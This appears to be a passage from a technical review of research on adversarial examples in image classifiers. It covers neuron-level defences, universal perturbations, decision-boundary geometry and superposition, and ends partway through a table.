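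Random noise produced a large part of the same benefit. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the image without selecting any neurons, raised accuracy under IGO on Imagenette from 0% to 46.0%. Damping did better, so selecting neurons probably helps, but measuring how much would require a comparison with damping the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

A fixed list also doesn't imply that every attack uses the same neurons, because Islam and colleagues merge the lists from many images. In one ImageNet test using the top 2% of neurons, they switched the listed neurons off completely. Accuracy on attacked images was 67% when they built the list from 5% of the calibration pairs, but only 28% when they used all of them. Adding pairs can change the result only by adding neurons to the list, so different images must have contributed different neurons, until the list included so many that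 switching them off harmed the network.

Islam and colleagues got nearly the full benefit from damping neurons in layer 0 alone, while damping only the last few layers left accuracy close to zero. The best place to damp neurons was therefore far from the layers where the attacks' effects were most visible.

### Masks that change with the image

Other defences choose which neurons to switch off separately for each image. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) bases its method on how activations changed when five CIFAR-10 networks were attacked. In successful attacks, activations fell on average by 33% in neurons important to the true label, rose by 33% in neurons important to the wrong label, and changed by less than 1% in other neurons. This agrees with the earlier evidence that attacks act through ordinary detectors.

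Kulkarni and Weng tried to block this shift by running each image through the network twice. The first run gives a provisional label. In the second run, they keep only the neurons most important to that label in one late layer, typically 50 out of 512 or 640, and switch off the rest. One way they rank the neurons is by switching each one off in turn and measuring how much the label's logit falls.

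If an attack fools the first run, the second run keeps the neurons for the wrong label and the defence can't help. Kulkarni and Weng therefore add a little random noise to the image in the first run. They tested the defence with AutoAttack, a standard series of strong attacks, and then with a set of nine attacks, including some designed to mislead the first run. In the second test, an image counted as correctly labelled only if the network withstood all nine attacks. The table gives accuracy on attacked images for one CIFAR-10 network already trained to resist attacks.

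| Neurons kept in the second run | Noise in the first run | AutoAttack | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no defence) | No | 56.17% | 56.12% |
| 50 random ones per label | No | 56.14% | 56.12% |
| 50 most important per label | No | 58.59% | 56.12% |
| 50 most important per label | Yes | 59.61% | 57.88% |

Without noise, keeping the important neurons improved accuracy by more than two points against AutoAttack but did not improve it against the full set of attacks. With noise, some of the improvement remained. Neither noise alone nor random neurons with noise had a noticeable effect, so the defence needed both the noise and the right neurons.

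Across all the networks that Kulkarni and Weng tested, the gains against the full set of attacks ranged from 0.6 to 3 percentage points. These gains are much smaller than those for Inception-v3 and ViT-Base but, unlike them, persisted under attacks designed for the defended network. They aren't evidence for a universal component, because the neurons that the method switches off depend on the provisional label.

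In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested CAS and CIFS, two earlier methods that suppress different channels for each image. Both add a trainable module to the network. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFS raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.1% to 51.3%, but lowered it under AutoAttack from 44.3% to 43.7%. CIFS also lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.0% to 80.6%. CAS likewise raised accuracy under PGD and lowered it under AutoAttack.

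One possible reason is gradient masking, in which a change to a network makes its gradients less useful to an attacker without making the network harder to fool. PGD depends on gradients, so it may then fail even though successful perturbations still exist. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

Gonçalves and colleagues propose a new method that turns channels down by different amounts instead of removing them. It did better than the earlier two methods, raising accuracy by more than nine points under 20-step PGD, to 58.7%, but by only three points under AutoAttack, to 47.3%.

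### Necessary and sufficient components

In GoogLeNet, Rathi and Yu found 184 different top neurons in attacks on 256 images. This pattern and the one in Inception-v3 could both occur in the same network, though they may seem to conflict, because switching off a component and restoring its clean activation test different things. Switching it off tests whether an attack can succeed without the component, while restoring its clean activation tests whether the attack depends on changing that activation.

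Suppose a network has an early edge filter with activation e and a late dial detector with activation d. The dial detector can raise the logit for "magnetic compass" only when the edge filter is active, so the lead of "sombrero" over "magnetic compass" is

8 − e · d.

On the clean image, e = 1 and d = 0, so "sombrero" leads by 8. An attack leaves the edge filter unchanged but raises d to 20, so "sombrero" trails by 12.

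- Restoring the dial detector to 0 brings back the full lead of 8, a patch effect of 1.
- Restoring the edge filter changes nothing, because its activation was already 1. Its patch effect is 0.
- Switching off the edge filter makes the product zero, so "sombrero" leads by 8 again and the attack fails.

An attack from "zebra" to "tiger" could work in the same way through a stripe detector that depends on the same edge filter. The best neuron to restore would then differ between the two images, but switching off the edge filter would stop both attacks. It would also stop the network from recognising real compasses and tigers, so accuracy on clean images would fall.

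The edge filter in this example is necessary for both attacks, because neither works without it. It isn't sufficient for either, because copying its activation from the attacked image into a run on the clean image wouldn't produce the wrong label. The dial detector is necessary and sufficient, but only for the compass attack.

Inception-v3 has a broadly similar structure. Ghorbani and Zou found that more of the 100 filters most important to overall accuracy were in early layers, while filters important to a single class were more common in late layers. An attack may therefore need both early filters that all images share and late filters that depend on the labels. This is a guess, because Ghorbani and Zou don't report which layers contain the 16 filters that matter most to attacks, but it is consistent with the success of damping layer 0 alone in ViT-Base.

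Rathi and Yu's count of top neurons could also miss a shared set. If each of 16 filters had a patch effect of 0.05 on every image and the effects simply added up, restoring all 16 would undo 80% of any attack. But if a different neuron on each image had an effect of 0.2, that neuron would rank first and the count would miss the 16 filters.

A third possibility is that the set combines many separate lists of neurons, as in NeuroShield-ViT. Switching off the dial detector and the stripe detector together would stop both the compass and the tiger attacks, although the attacks share neither neuron. This is less likely in Inception-v3, where switching off 16 filters stopped attacks towards random targets among 1,000 labels, because 16 filters are too few to include a separate detector for each target.

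Researchers could test which explanation is right by running both kinds of experiment on Inception-v3. They could restore the clean activations of the 16 filters, singly and together, during attacks on new images. They could also insert the filters' attacked activations into runs on clean images. If that produced the target labels, the filters would be sufficient for the attacks as well as necessary.

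The evidence that the 16 filters are "necessary" covers only perturbations that PGD found while those filters were on. Some of the many other perturbations that fool the network may not need the filters, and an attacker can find them by running PGD again on the altered network.

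## Does one perturbation that fools most images imply one component inside?

No, one pixel pattern can fool a classifier on most images while acting through different neurons on different images. Researchers have mainly explained such patterns geometrically, by showing that similar directions in pixel space can lead many images to a wrong label. Measurements inside networks suggest that such a pattern often has similar effects on different images, especially in late layers. But no published study appears to have patched individual neurons to test whether the same ones are responsible each time.

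### Finding a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a universal perturbation as a vector v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ξ limits the size of v, f(x) is the label the network gives image x, and P is the probability over natural images. With δ = 0.2, for example, v must change the label of at least 80% of images. The fooling rate is the share of images whose label changes, including images the network had already mislabelled.

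Their algorithm builds the pattern up gradually.

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Add v to the first image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
3. If it doesn't, find the smallest extra perturbation that changes this image's label, and add it to v.
4. If v now exceeds the limit ξ, bring it back within the limit.
5. Go through the whole set repeatedly until the fooling rate reaches 1 − δ.

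The researchers used 10,000 training images to make each pattern and let no colour value change by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then tested each pattern on 50,000 new images, using both the network it was made on and five others.

| Network used to make the pattern | Fooling rate on that network | Fooling rates on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
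| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

A pattern the algorithm made from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images, even though 500 images can't cover all 1,000 labels.

Each network also has many universal perturbations. Going through the training images in a different order gave a different pattern, and the five that the researchers compared were nearly at right angles to one another. They also trained VGG-F further on images carrying ten such patterns. A newly computed pattern then fooled it on 76.2% of images instead of 93.7%, and more rounds of this training did not improve this further.

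### Correlated decision boundaries

To explain why one pattern works on so many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the decision boundary, the set of points in pixel space where the network's top two labels tie. For each image x, let r(x) be the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. It meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They tested whether these directions are related across images.

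1. Compute r(x) for many images.
2. Scale each r(x) to length 1 and make it a column of a matrix N.
3. Compute the singular values of N, which measure how evenly the columns spread over independent directions. If all n columns were identical, the first singular value would be √n and the rest zero. If the columns were all at right angles, every singular value would be 1.
4. Do the same for random directions and compare.

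In CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly for real images but slowly for random directions. The smallest changes that produce a wrong label therefore lie largely within a small part of pixel space.

The researchers then took the 100 most important directions from this analysis and drew a random vector from the space they span. This vector, with an ℓ2 length of 2,000, fooled the network on 38% of new images. A random vector of the same length from all of pixel space fooled it on only 10%, and the pattern from their algorithm fooled it on 85%.

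A rough calculation gives a similar figure for the 100 directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image, which implies that the shortest route to the boundary is only about 50 long. A random vector of length 2,000 spread over all of the roughly 150,000 directions in the space typically moves an image only about 5 along that route. A vector of the same length spread over just the 100 directions moves it about 200, but away from the boundary as often as towards it. If the boundaries were flat and all the shortest routes lay within the 100 directions, the vector would move about 40% of images across a boundary.

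### Curved boundaries

A pattern that pushes one image across a flat boundary may move another image away from its own boundary, so flat boundaries don't easily explain fooling rates of 80% or 90%. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) proves one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones.

The theorem for flat decision boundaries assumes that the shortest paths from images to the boundary lie almost entirely within one m-dimensional subspace. Under this assumption, there is a vector v such that, for nearly every image, either adding or subtracting v changes the label. The length of v grows with √m, whereas the length of random noise needed to change labels grows with the square root of the number of pixel values.

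The curved theorem guarantees that adding a single vector makes the classifier get most images wrong. It assumes that the boundary curves around most images along m directions. Suppose the boundary is 1 unit in front of an image. If it is flat, moving sideways never reaches it. If it is part of a circle of radius 25 that surrounds the image, moving 7 units left or right reaches it, so the vector can't fail by pointing the wrong way.

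If κ measures the curvature and the boundary is 1 unit away, the theorem guarantees a universal perturbation no longer than

√(2 log(2/δ) / m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The stronger the curvature, the smaller the perturbation.

The researchers tested this on LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They found the directions in which the boundary curved most on average near 100 images, and drew random vectors from the space that these directions span. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, and were a fifth as long as random noise would have to be to do the same. Random vectors from the space spanned by the shortest routes to the boundary did much worse. Almost any vector from the first space will work, which explains why universal perturbations are so varied and why training against ten of them helped so little. The directions of strong curvature also partly coincide in different networks, which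 would help the perturbations transfer.

For ImageNet networks, the evidence of curvature is mainly example cross-sections of the boundary. The theorems concern only which label each point in pixel space receives, not how the network computes it. The flat theorem also covers linear classifiers, which compute each logit directly from the pixels and have no hidden neurons. With L labels, their shortest routes to the boundary span at most L − 1 directions, so they have universal perturbations too. A universal perturbation therefore doesn't require a hidden component.

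### From a shared direction to a shared component

A perturbation that fools most images implies a shared component only if it affects the label through the same neurons in every image. In most convolutional networks, a neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, and the rest of the image determines how close the neuron is to that threshold. The same perturbation can therefore act through different neurons in different images, which would not happen if neurons responded in proportion to their inputs.

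Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, write this out for a simple convolutional network. A small perturbation v changes the activations of layer i by approximately J(x)v, where

J(x) = Dᵢ(x) Mᵢ ··· D₁(x) M₁.

Each M contains the weights of one layer, which are the same for every image. Each D(x) contains a 1 for every neuron in that layer that is active on image x and a 0 for every neuron that isn't, so the neurons that pass the perturbation on can differ between images.

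A small example shows how one pattern can change two labels through different neurons. Suppose a network receives three pixel values, a, b and s, and has two neurons:

A = max(0, a + s − 1)

B = max(0, b + s − 1).

The right label's score exceeds the wrong label's by 1 − 10(A + B). In the first image, a = 1 and both b and s are 0. In the second, b = 1 and both a and s are 0. The perturbation raises s by 0.2 and does not change a or b.

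| | A | B | Lead of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First image with the perturbation | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| Second image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second image with the perturbation | 0 | 0.2 | −1 |

The same perturbation changes the labels of both images, through neuron A in the first and neuron B in the second. Restoring A corrects the first label but not the second.

This network would also show correlated boundaries. The shortest route to the wrong label raises a and s on the first image, and b and s on the second, by 0.05 each. Because both routes include s, the singular values are about 1.22 and 0.71. Both would be 1 if the routes were at right angles. The geometric evidence could therefore look the same whether or not the attacks share a neuron.

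An experimenter who tested directions instead of neurons would find a shared effect here, because the perturbation raises the sum A + B on both images. But if A supported the label "magnetic compass" and B supported "tiger", the two attacks would have only the pixel pattern in common.

### Disturbing the early layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, made universal perturbations by aiming at a hidden layer instead of the label. They looked for the v that maximises

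Σ ‖J(xⱼ)v‖^q, summing over a small set of images xⱼ,

where J(xⱼ)v is again the approximate change in the layer's activations, the bars denote the q-norm, and q controls how much the largest changes count. The solution is a generalised singular vector of the matrices J stacked on top of one another.

Khrulkov and Oseledets used only 64 images to produce patterns with fooling rates of 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Targeting layers near the input generally worked better than targeting layers near the output. The patterns often looked like dense networks of edges, similar to pictures that other researchers had made to activate edge-detecting neurons in GoogLeNet. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest the patterns work by disrupting edge detection.

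Their method shows that an attacker can find a universal perturbation without looking for a shared neuron. The sum measures the total change in a layer's activations, regardless of which neurons change. A pattern that strongly changes one neuron on an image of a hat and a different neuron on an image of a zebra scores as highly as a pattern that changes the same neuron by the same amounts on both images.

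Tursynbek and colleagues found that the choice of images hardly affects these patterns, and that even plain white images give similar ones. They then tested random Turing patterns, which are stripes and spots like those that simple chemical reactions can produce. Although made without any information about the network, the random Turing patterns had fooling rates of 53% on MobileNetV2 and VGG-19 and 45% on Inception-v3. If almost any texture of this kind works, universal perturbations may disturb many early filters at once instead of exploiting one weakness.

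### Patterns that act like objects

Late layers provide more reason to suspect a shared component, because universal perturbations tend to produce the same few wrong labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet in which an arrow runs from each label to the one that most of its images received after the perturbation. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to a single label. They hadn't chosen these dominant labels as targets, and they suggest that such labels occupy large regions of pixel space.

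When attacks make GoogLeNet give images of a hat and a spoon the same dominant label, both attacks must raise that label's logit relative to the others. But GoogLeNet computes each logit from 1,024 filters, and different filters could cause the rise on each image.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared how much the image and the perturbation each influence all 1,000 of VGG-19's logits. They ran the network on the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two together, then measured how closely the logits for the combined input correlated with those for each input alone.

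When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the combined logits correlated more strongly with the perturbation's logits than with the image's, for which the correlation was close to zero. The network treated the perturbation much like an object and the photograph much like background noise. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated the image, though less strongly. By contrast, the logits of a PGD perturbation made for one image had little correlation with the combined logits, even though the perturbation changed the label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a perturbation forms the features of the wrong label only in combination with its image.

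If a perturbation produces similar logits alone and when added to a photograph, it probably acts through similar components on many photographs. This makes a shared component more plausible for targeted universal perturbations than for ordinary attacks. But different neurons can produce similar logits, and these attacks all target the label "sea lion", so the shared component might just be the network's sea lion detector.

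The effect of a pattern also depends on the network. One pattern made for GoogLeNet caused that network to label 62% of images "sea lion". On four other networks, the same pattern changed the label of 35% to 53% of images, but almost never to "sea lion".

Results from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, are similarly suggestive. According to *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), untargeted universal perturbations made for CLIP contain recognisable shapes, often resembling buildings, although CLIP matches them to unrelated things such as cheese. Perturbations made for versions of CLIP trained on aerial and satellite images look like such images. The patterns therefore seem to reflect what each model learned, but they don't show which components respond to them.

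### Differences from attacks on single images

Even if a universal perturbation acts through one component, attacks made for single images might not. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared the two kinds of attack on a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. They made both with projected gradient descent (PGD), so the main difference was whether the perturbation had to work on one image or many.

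The universal perturbations contained visible pieces of the target, such as birds' heads, and the squares of the perturbation that looked most like the target were the most effective on their own. The universal perturbations still worked to some extent when they were shifted sideways or up and down, while perturbations made for one image did no better than chance once shifted by more than eight pixels.

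Different universal perturbations may share components even if they look unrelated when compared pixel by pixel. Convolutional filters slide across the image, so two copies of one texture, a few pixels apart, can activate the same filters while being nearly orthogonal as pixel vectors.

Park and colleagues also tested how much each kind of perturbation contains the features that networks normally use to recognise the target class. They added perturbations towards random classes to training images, relabelled each image with its target class, and trained new networks on the result, so that only the perturbation was useful for predicting the label. On normal test images, the new networks reached 74.5% accuracy when each perturbation had been made for a single image. Accuracy fell to 34.3% when each perturbation had to work on just 16 images, and to 23.2% when the perturbations were universal,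 compared with 10% by chance.

Attacks on single images thus seem to draw on a wider range of the subtle features that networks use. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) likewise warns that the existence of universal perturbations doesn't mean that attacks made for individual images follow a regular pattern. A neuron found with universal perturbations might have little to do with the attacks on GoogLeNet that Rathi and Yu studied.

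### Tracing universal perturbations through layers

In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019) ran the closest experiment to patching across images. They ranked the filters in each layer by the total size of their weights, which limits how much a perturbation can change a filter's output. The ranking depends only on the network, so it is the same for every image. They then removed the perturbation's effect from the top half of the filters in the first layer and measured accuracy on 1,000 images.

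| Network | Clean images | With a universal perturbation | With half the first layer restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 58% | 10% | 56% |
| GoogLeNet | 70% | 25% | 68% |
| VGG-16 | 69% | 25% | 67% |

Restoring the top half of the filters in most later layers of CaffeNet and VGG-16 also recovered most of the lost accuracy. One fixed set of filters can therefore undo the perturbation on nearly all the images it affects. But the set is large (32 filters in GoogLeNet's first layer), and different images might depend on different filters within it. Borkar and colleagues don't report restoring single filters or a random half, so it's unclear how much the choice of filters matters.

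They turned the finding into a defence by training small additional units to repair the top half of the filters in up to six layers. After they trained the defence further on attacks against it, a universal perturbation recomputed for the defended CaffeNet reached a fooling rate of at most 42%, compared with 90% without the defence. This is better evidence than a test with perturbations computed for the undefended network, but it covers only universal perturbations, and the repair involves a large part of the network.

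Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, followed targeted universal perturbations through the layers of several networks. They converted the activations in each layer into shares p that add up to one, then computed the entropy

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is high when many neurons are about equally active and low when a few dominate. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, clean and perturbed images produced similar entropy. In the deep layers, perturbed images produced clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. The researchers believe a few features from the perturbation dominate the prediction.

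However, entropy doesn't identify those features. A layer dominated by a dial detector can have the same entropy as one dominated by a stripe detector, so low entropy on every image doesn't mean that the same neurons dominate in each case. A late divergence also isn't unique to universal perturbations, since Islam and colleagues found one in a vision transformer with attacks fitted to individual images.

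### An experiment to test for a shared component

A direct test would repeat Rathi and Yu's patching experiment with one universal perturbation added to several hundred images. If the perturbation acts through the same filters in every image, the filters with large effects on an image of a hat should also have large effects on an image of a zebra.

The experimenter should compare these results with PGD perturbations made separately for each image and aimed at the same wrong labels. If the universal perturbation produced much more similar patch effects across images, the similarity would come from the shared pattern. If both kinds produced equally similar effects, the images might share only the detectors for the wrong label. Comparing images that receive different dominant labels would help rule this out.

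If the same filters did stand out, the experimenter would still need to restore them on new images and compare them with random filters.

A fixed pattern also makes it easy to test for a shared direction. The experimenter could average the change that the pattern causes in a layer over many images, then subtract this average from the layer's activations on new perturbed images. If this restored the correct labels, the pattern would act largely through one direction in that layer, even if no single neuron mattered much. The experimenter could then subtract the same average from activations under a second universal perturbation and under ordinary PGD attacks, to see whether the direction is specific to the first pattern or other attacks also depend on it.

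## Why might different images fail through different neurons?

One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. An attacker can then create a false signal for one feature by slightly activating many others that overlap with it. The most useful features to activate depend on the true label and the target. Experiments on very small networks support this explanation well, but the evidence from real image classifiers is weaker. Nobody appears to have tested whether superposition explains why the most important neuron in GoogLeNet changes with the photograph and the target.

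### How small pushes add up

The explanation assumes that a network represents each feature of an image, such as the presence of a dial, as a direction in a layer's activation space. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the layer's activations are approximately

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Stevinson and colleagues cite a proof that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. These directions overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

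A later layer can measure feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ. If every direction has length 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summing over every other feature i.

The first term is feature j's own activation. The sum is the interference from the other features, with each activation weighted by that feature's overlap with feature j.

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each of which responds to a different feature. The network also stores a 101st feature, dials, as a direction that gives each of the 100 neurons a weight of 0.1. This direction has length 1 and overlaps with each of the other features by 0.1. If a photograph without a dial fully activates three of those features, the reading for dials is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The network can ignore this false reading by treating any reading below 0.5 as zero.

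Now an attacker raises all 100 features by 0.1 each. The reading for dials rises by

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1,

which is as much as a real dial would add. No feature has changed by more than a tenth of its full strength. In this example the attack even changes the 100 activations exactly as a real dial would, so later layers can't tell the difference.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that networks learn the thresholds that filter out interference by training on ordinary images, where interference stays small. An attacker can coordinate many small activations so that their combined interference exceeds these thresholds. The false signals then enter the next layer, where the attacker can exploit overlapping features again.

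The choice of layer also matters in patching experiments. In this example, restoring one of the 100 neurons would remove only 1% of the false signal, but restoring a single dial neuron in the next layer would remove all of it.

### Attacks on a toy classifier

Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on a network so simple that they could work out the best attack on paper. Each input is a list of numbers, mostly zeros, divided into k groups. Each group stands for a class, and the right label is the class whose group has the largest sum. The network compresses the list into m numbers and computes k logits from them. If m is smaller than k, the network has to store the classes in superposition. The researchers can recalculate the sums after an attack to check that the right label hasn't changed.

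Let E be the matrix that compresses an input x, so that h = Ex, and let w_c be the weight vector for class c. A perturbation δ changes h by Eδ. It therefore raises the target t's lead over the true label s by

(w_t − w_s) · Eδ.

Among all perturbations of the same ℓ2 length, the one that raises this lead most points along

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

If vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves h, the attacker should change input i in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s). This can mean changing inputs that belong to neither the true class nor the target.

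Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each store three classes, here called "hat", "compass" and "ox", in two dimensions. In both networks, "hat" has the direction (1, 0) and "compass" has (0, 1). In the first, "ox" has the direction (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them, and the best attack from "hat" to "compass" does not change the ox inputs. In the second, "ox" has the direction (0.71, −0.71), and the best attack lowers the ox inputs 1.41 times as much as it lowers the hat inputs or raises the compass inputs. The two networks are equally compressed, so the difference between the attacks comes entirely from how the networks arrange the classes.

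The researchers then ran PGD and measured the cosine similarity between the perturbations it found and those given by the formula. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations averaged zero.

This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. The toy network is linear, so the formula is also the gradient of the target's lead, and PGD should follow it whether or not the classes overlap. Other researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and got even closer matches. Their targeted attacks also matched the formula in networks without superposition, where the attacks failed. Zero is also a low baseline, because the random perturbations that happened to fool their networks had an average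 cosine similarity with the best perturbation of 0.64 in the smallest network and 0.21 in the largest.

Changing the amount of superposition gives stronger evidence. The table shows accuracy under attack when the network compresses its input into two numbers.

| Classes per dimension | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% |

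The replication trained its networks for four times as many steps, which may explain its higher figures. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

The toy networks also suggest why some attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting points to store seven classes in two dimensions. When the classes appeared independently in the training data, the networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often appeared together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. They also prove that if one network's arrangement is a rotated copy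 of another's, the two networks have the same best attacks.

The replication found the same trend but raised doubts about its cause. Stevinson and colleagues think networks arrange classes that often appear together to minimize interference between them. In the replication, networks with too few dimensions did nearly the opposite, moving such classes onto almost the same direction.

### The same test in vision transformers

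In a real classifier, many layers separate the pixels from the class directions. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether those directions still shape attacks by training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck just before the logits. The bottleneck reduces each image to m numbers, from which the network computes all ten logits.

For each successful attack, they used gradients to estimate how far the perturbation pushed each class's logit up or down. They also predicted these pushes from the last layer's weights alone, using w_c · (w_t − w_s) for class c. They then correlated the estimated and predicted pushes, leaving out the true label and the target because the attack is designed to change those two. All figures below are for attacks with ε = 2/255.

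| Numbers in the bottleneck | Correlation | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With a tight bottleneck, the overlap between class directions predicts very well which other labels an attack will affect. This is expected, since the changes in all ten logits depend on just two numbers. With ten numbers for ten classes, the directions no longer have to overlap, and the prediction is poor. ResNet-50 showed a similar drop, from 0.80 to 0.33.

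However, the last column shows that removing the bottleneck doesn't make the network harder to fool. Attacks removed about 80% of the correct labels with the tightest bottleneck and 85% with the widest. So overlap between the class directions can determine the form of an attack without being the main reason it succeeds. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

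Networks can develop a bottleneck without having one built in. The researchers trained vision transformers that had 384 numbers before the logits, using different amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in those numbers fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Overlap doesn't always follow a consistent pattern, though. Stevinson and colleagues took a transformer trained on millions of ImageNet pictures and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck. It labelled nearly every image correctly. Its class directions were about evenly spaced, and their order changed between training runs. The researchers think the less accurate networks developed similar arrangements because they all confused the same pairs of classes.

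### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis looked for a causal link in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct all 100. When features are rarely active, the network can store more of them with little interference, so the researchers controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared. Of the 30 networks they trained this way, those that stored more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

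When Gorton and Lewis change how often features appear, they also change the inputs on which they measure vulnerability. They argue that this should work against the trend they found, because fewer active features leave an attacker fewer routes through the network.

They then reversed the experiment by training the toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given feature frequency, the adversarially trained networks stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network interfered about twice as much as those in the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. The two three-class networks above also illustrate this.

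In ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, because there is no known way to change superposition directly in a real network. There is also no known way to measure it directly, so they used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a proxy. An SAE is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary. More superposition should increase the error, because the SAE has more features to represent and more overlaps to separate.

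With the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of ordinary networks. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no explanation other than reduced superposition. But the activations of adversarially trained networks may instead vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if no features overlapped.

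In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, by Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), "adversarial" means ordinary blur and random noise, not perturbations calculated to fool the network. Gao and colleagues briefly retrained a vision transformer on altered images, and its accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Yet the similarity between the SAE features of clean and blurred images barely changed. Training on blur also didn't help with noise. The study shows that one kind of robustness can improve without much change in features, which may seem to conflict with the previous result, but it provides little evidence about attacks.

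### SAE features in attacked images

If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features at once. Gorton and Lewis counted the active SAE features in ResNet18 on 100,000 images of each kind.

| Layers of ResNet18 | Clean | Single-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
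| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

In the last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack barely changed the number. Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack with many steps can better exploit interference that builds up through the layers. But an SAE may also need more features to approximate any activations that differ from those it was trained on. Testing ordinary images from datasets the SAE wasn't trained on would help separate these explanations.

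Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary comparison in CLIP, a much larger model. They used SAEs with 49,152 features per layer and 10,000 images that CLIP had labelled correctly before an attack and wrongly after it. To check whether the SAEs preserved the attacks, they first replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. With layer 2, 5 or 8 replaced, CLIP still mislabelled 98% or 99% of the attacked images. With layer 11 replaced, it mislabelled 89%, but the reconstruction also caused errors on 14% of clean images.

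The SAE features therefore contain most of what makes the attacks work. The researchers also compared which features were active in clean, attacked and randomly noisy versions of each image, but they describe this comparison as exploratory. Neither it nor Gorton and Lewis's count shows whether attacks on a hat and a zebra activate the same extra features. To find out, future studies could list the features each attack adds, measure how much the lists overlap, and then switch off the shared features.

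### How one mechanism could use many sets of neurons

Interference could explain why attacks that work the same way act through different neurons. The second three-class network shows how this can happen. The table gives the relative changes the best attack makes to the inputs for each class.

| Attack | Hat inputs | Compass inputs | Ox inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat to compass | −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.41 |
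| Hat to ox | −0.29 | −0.71 | +0.29 |

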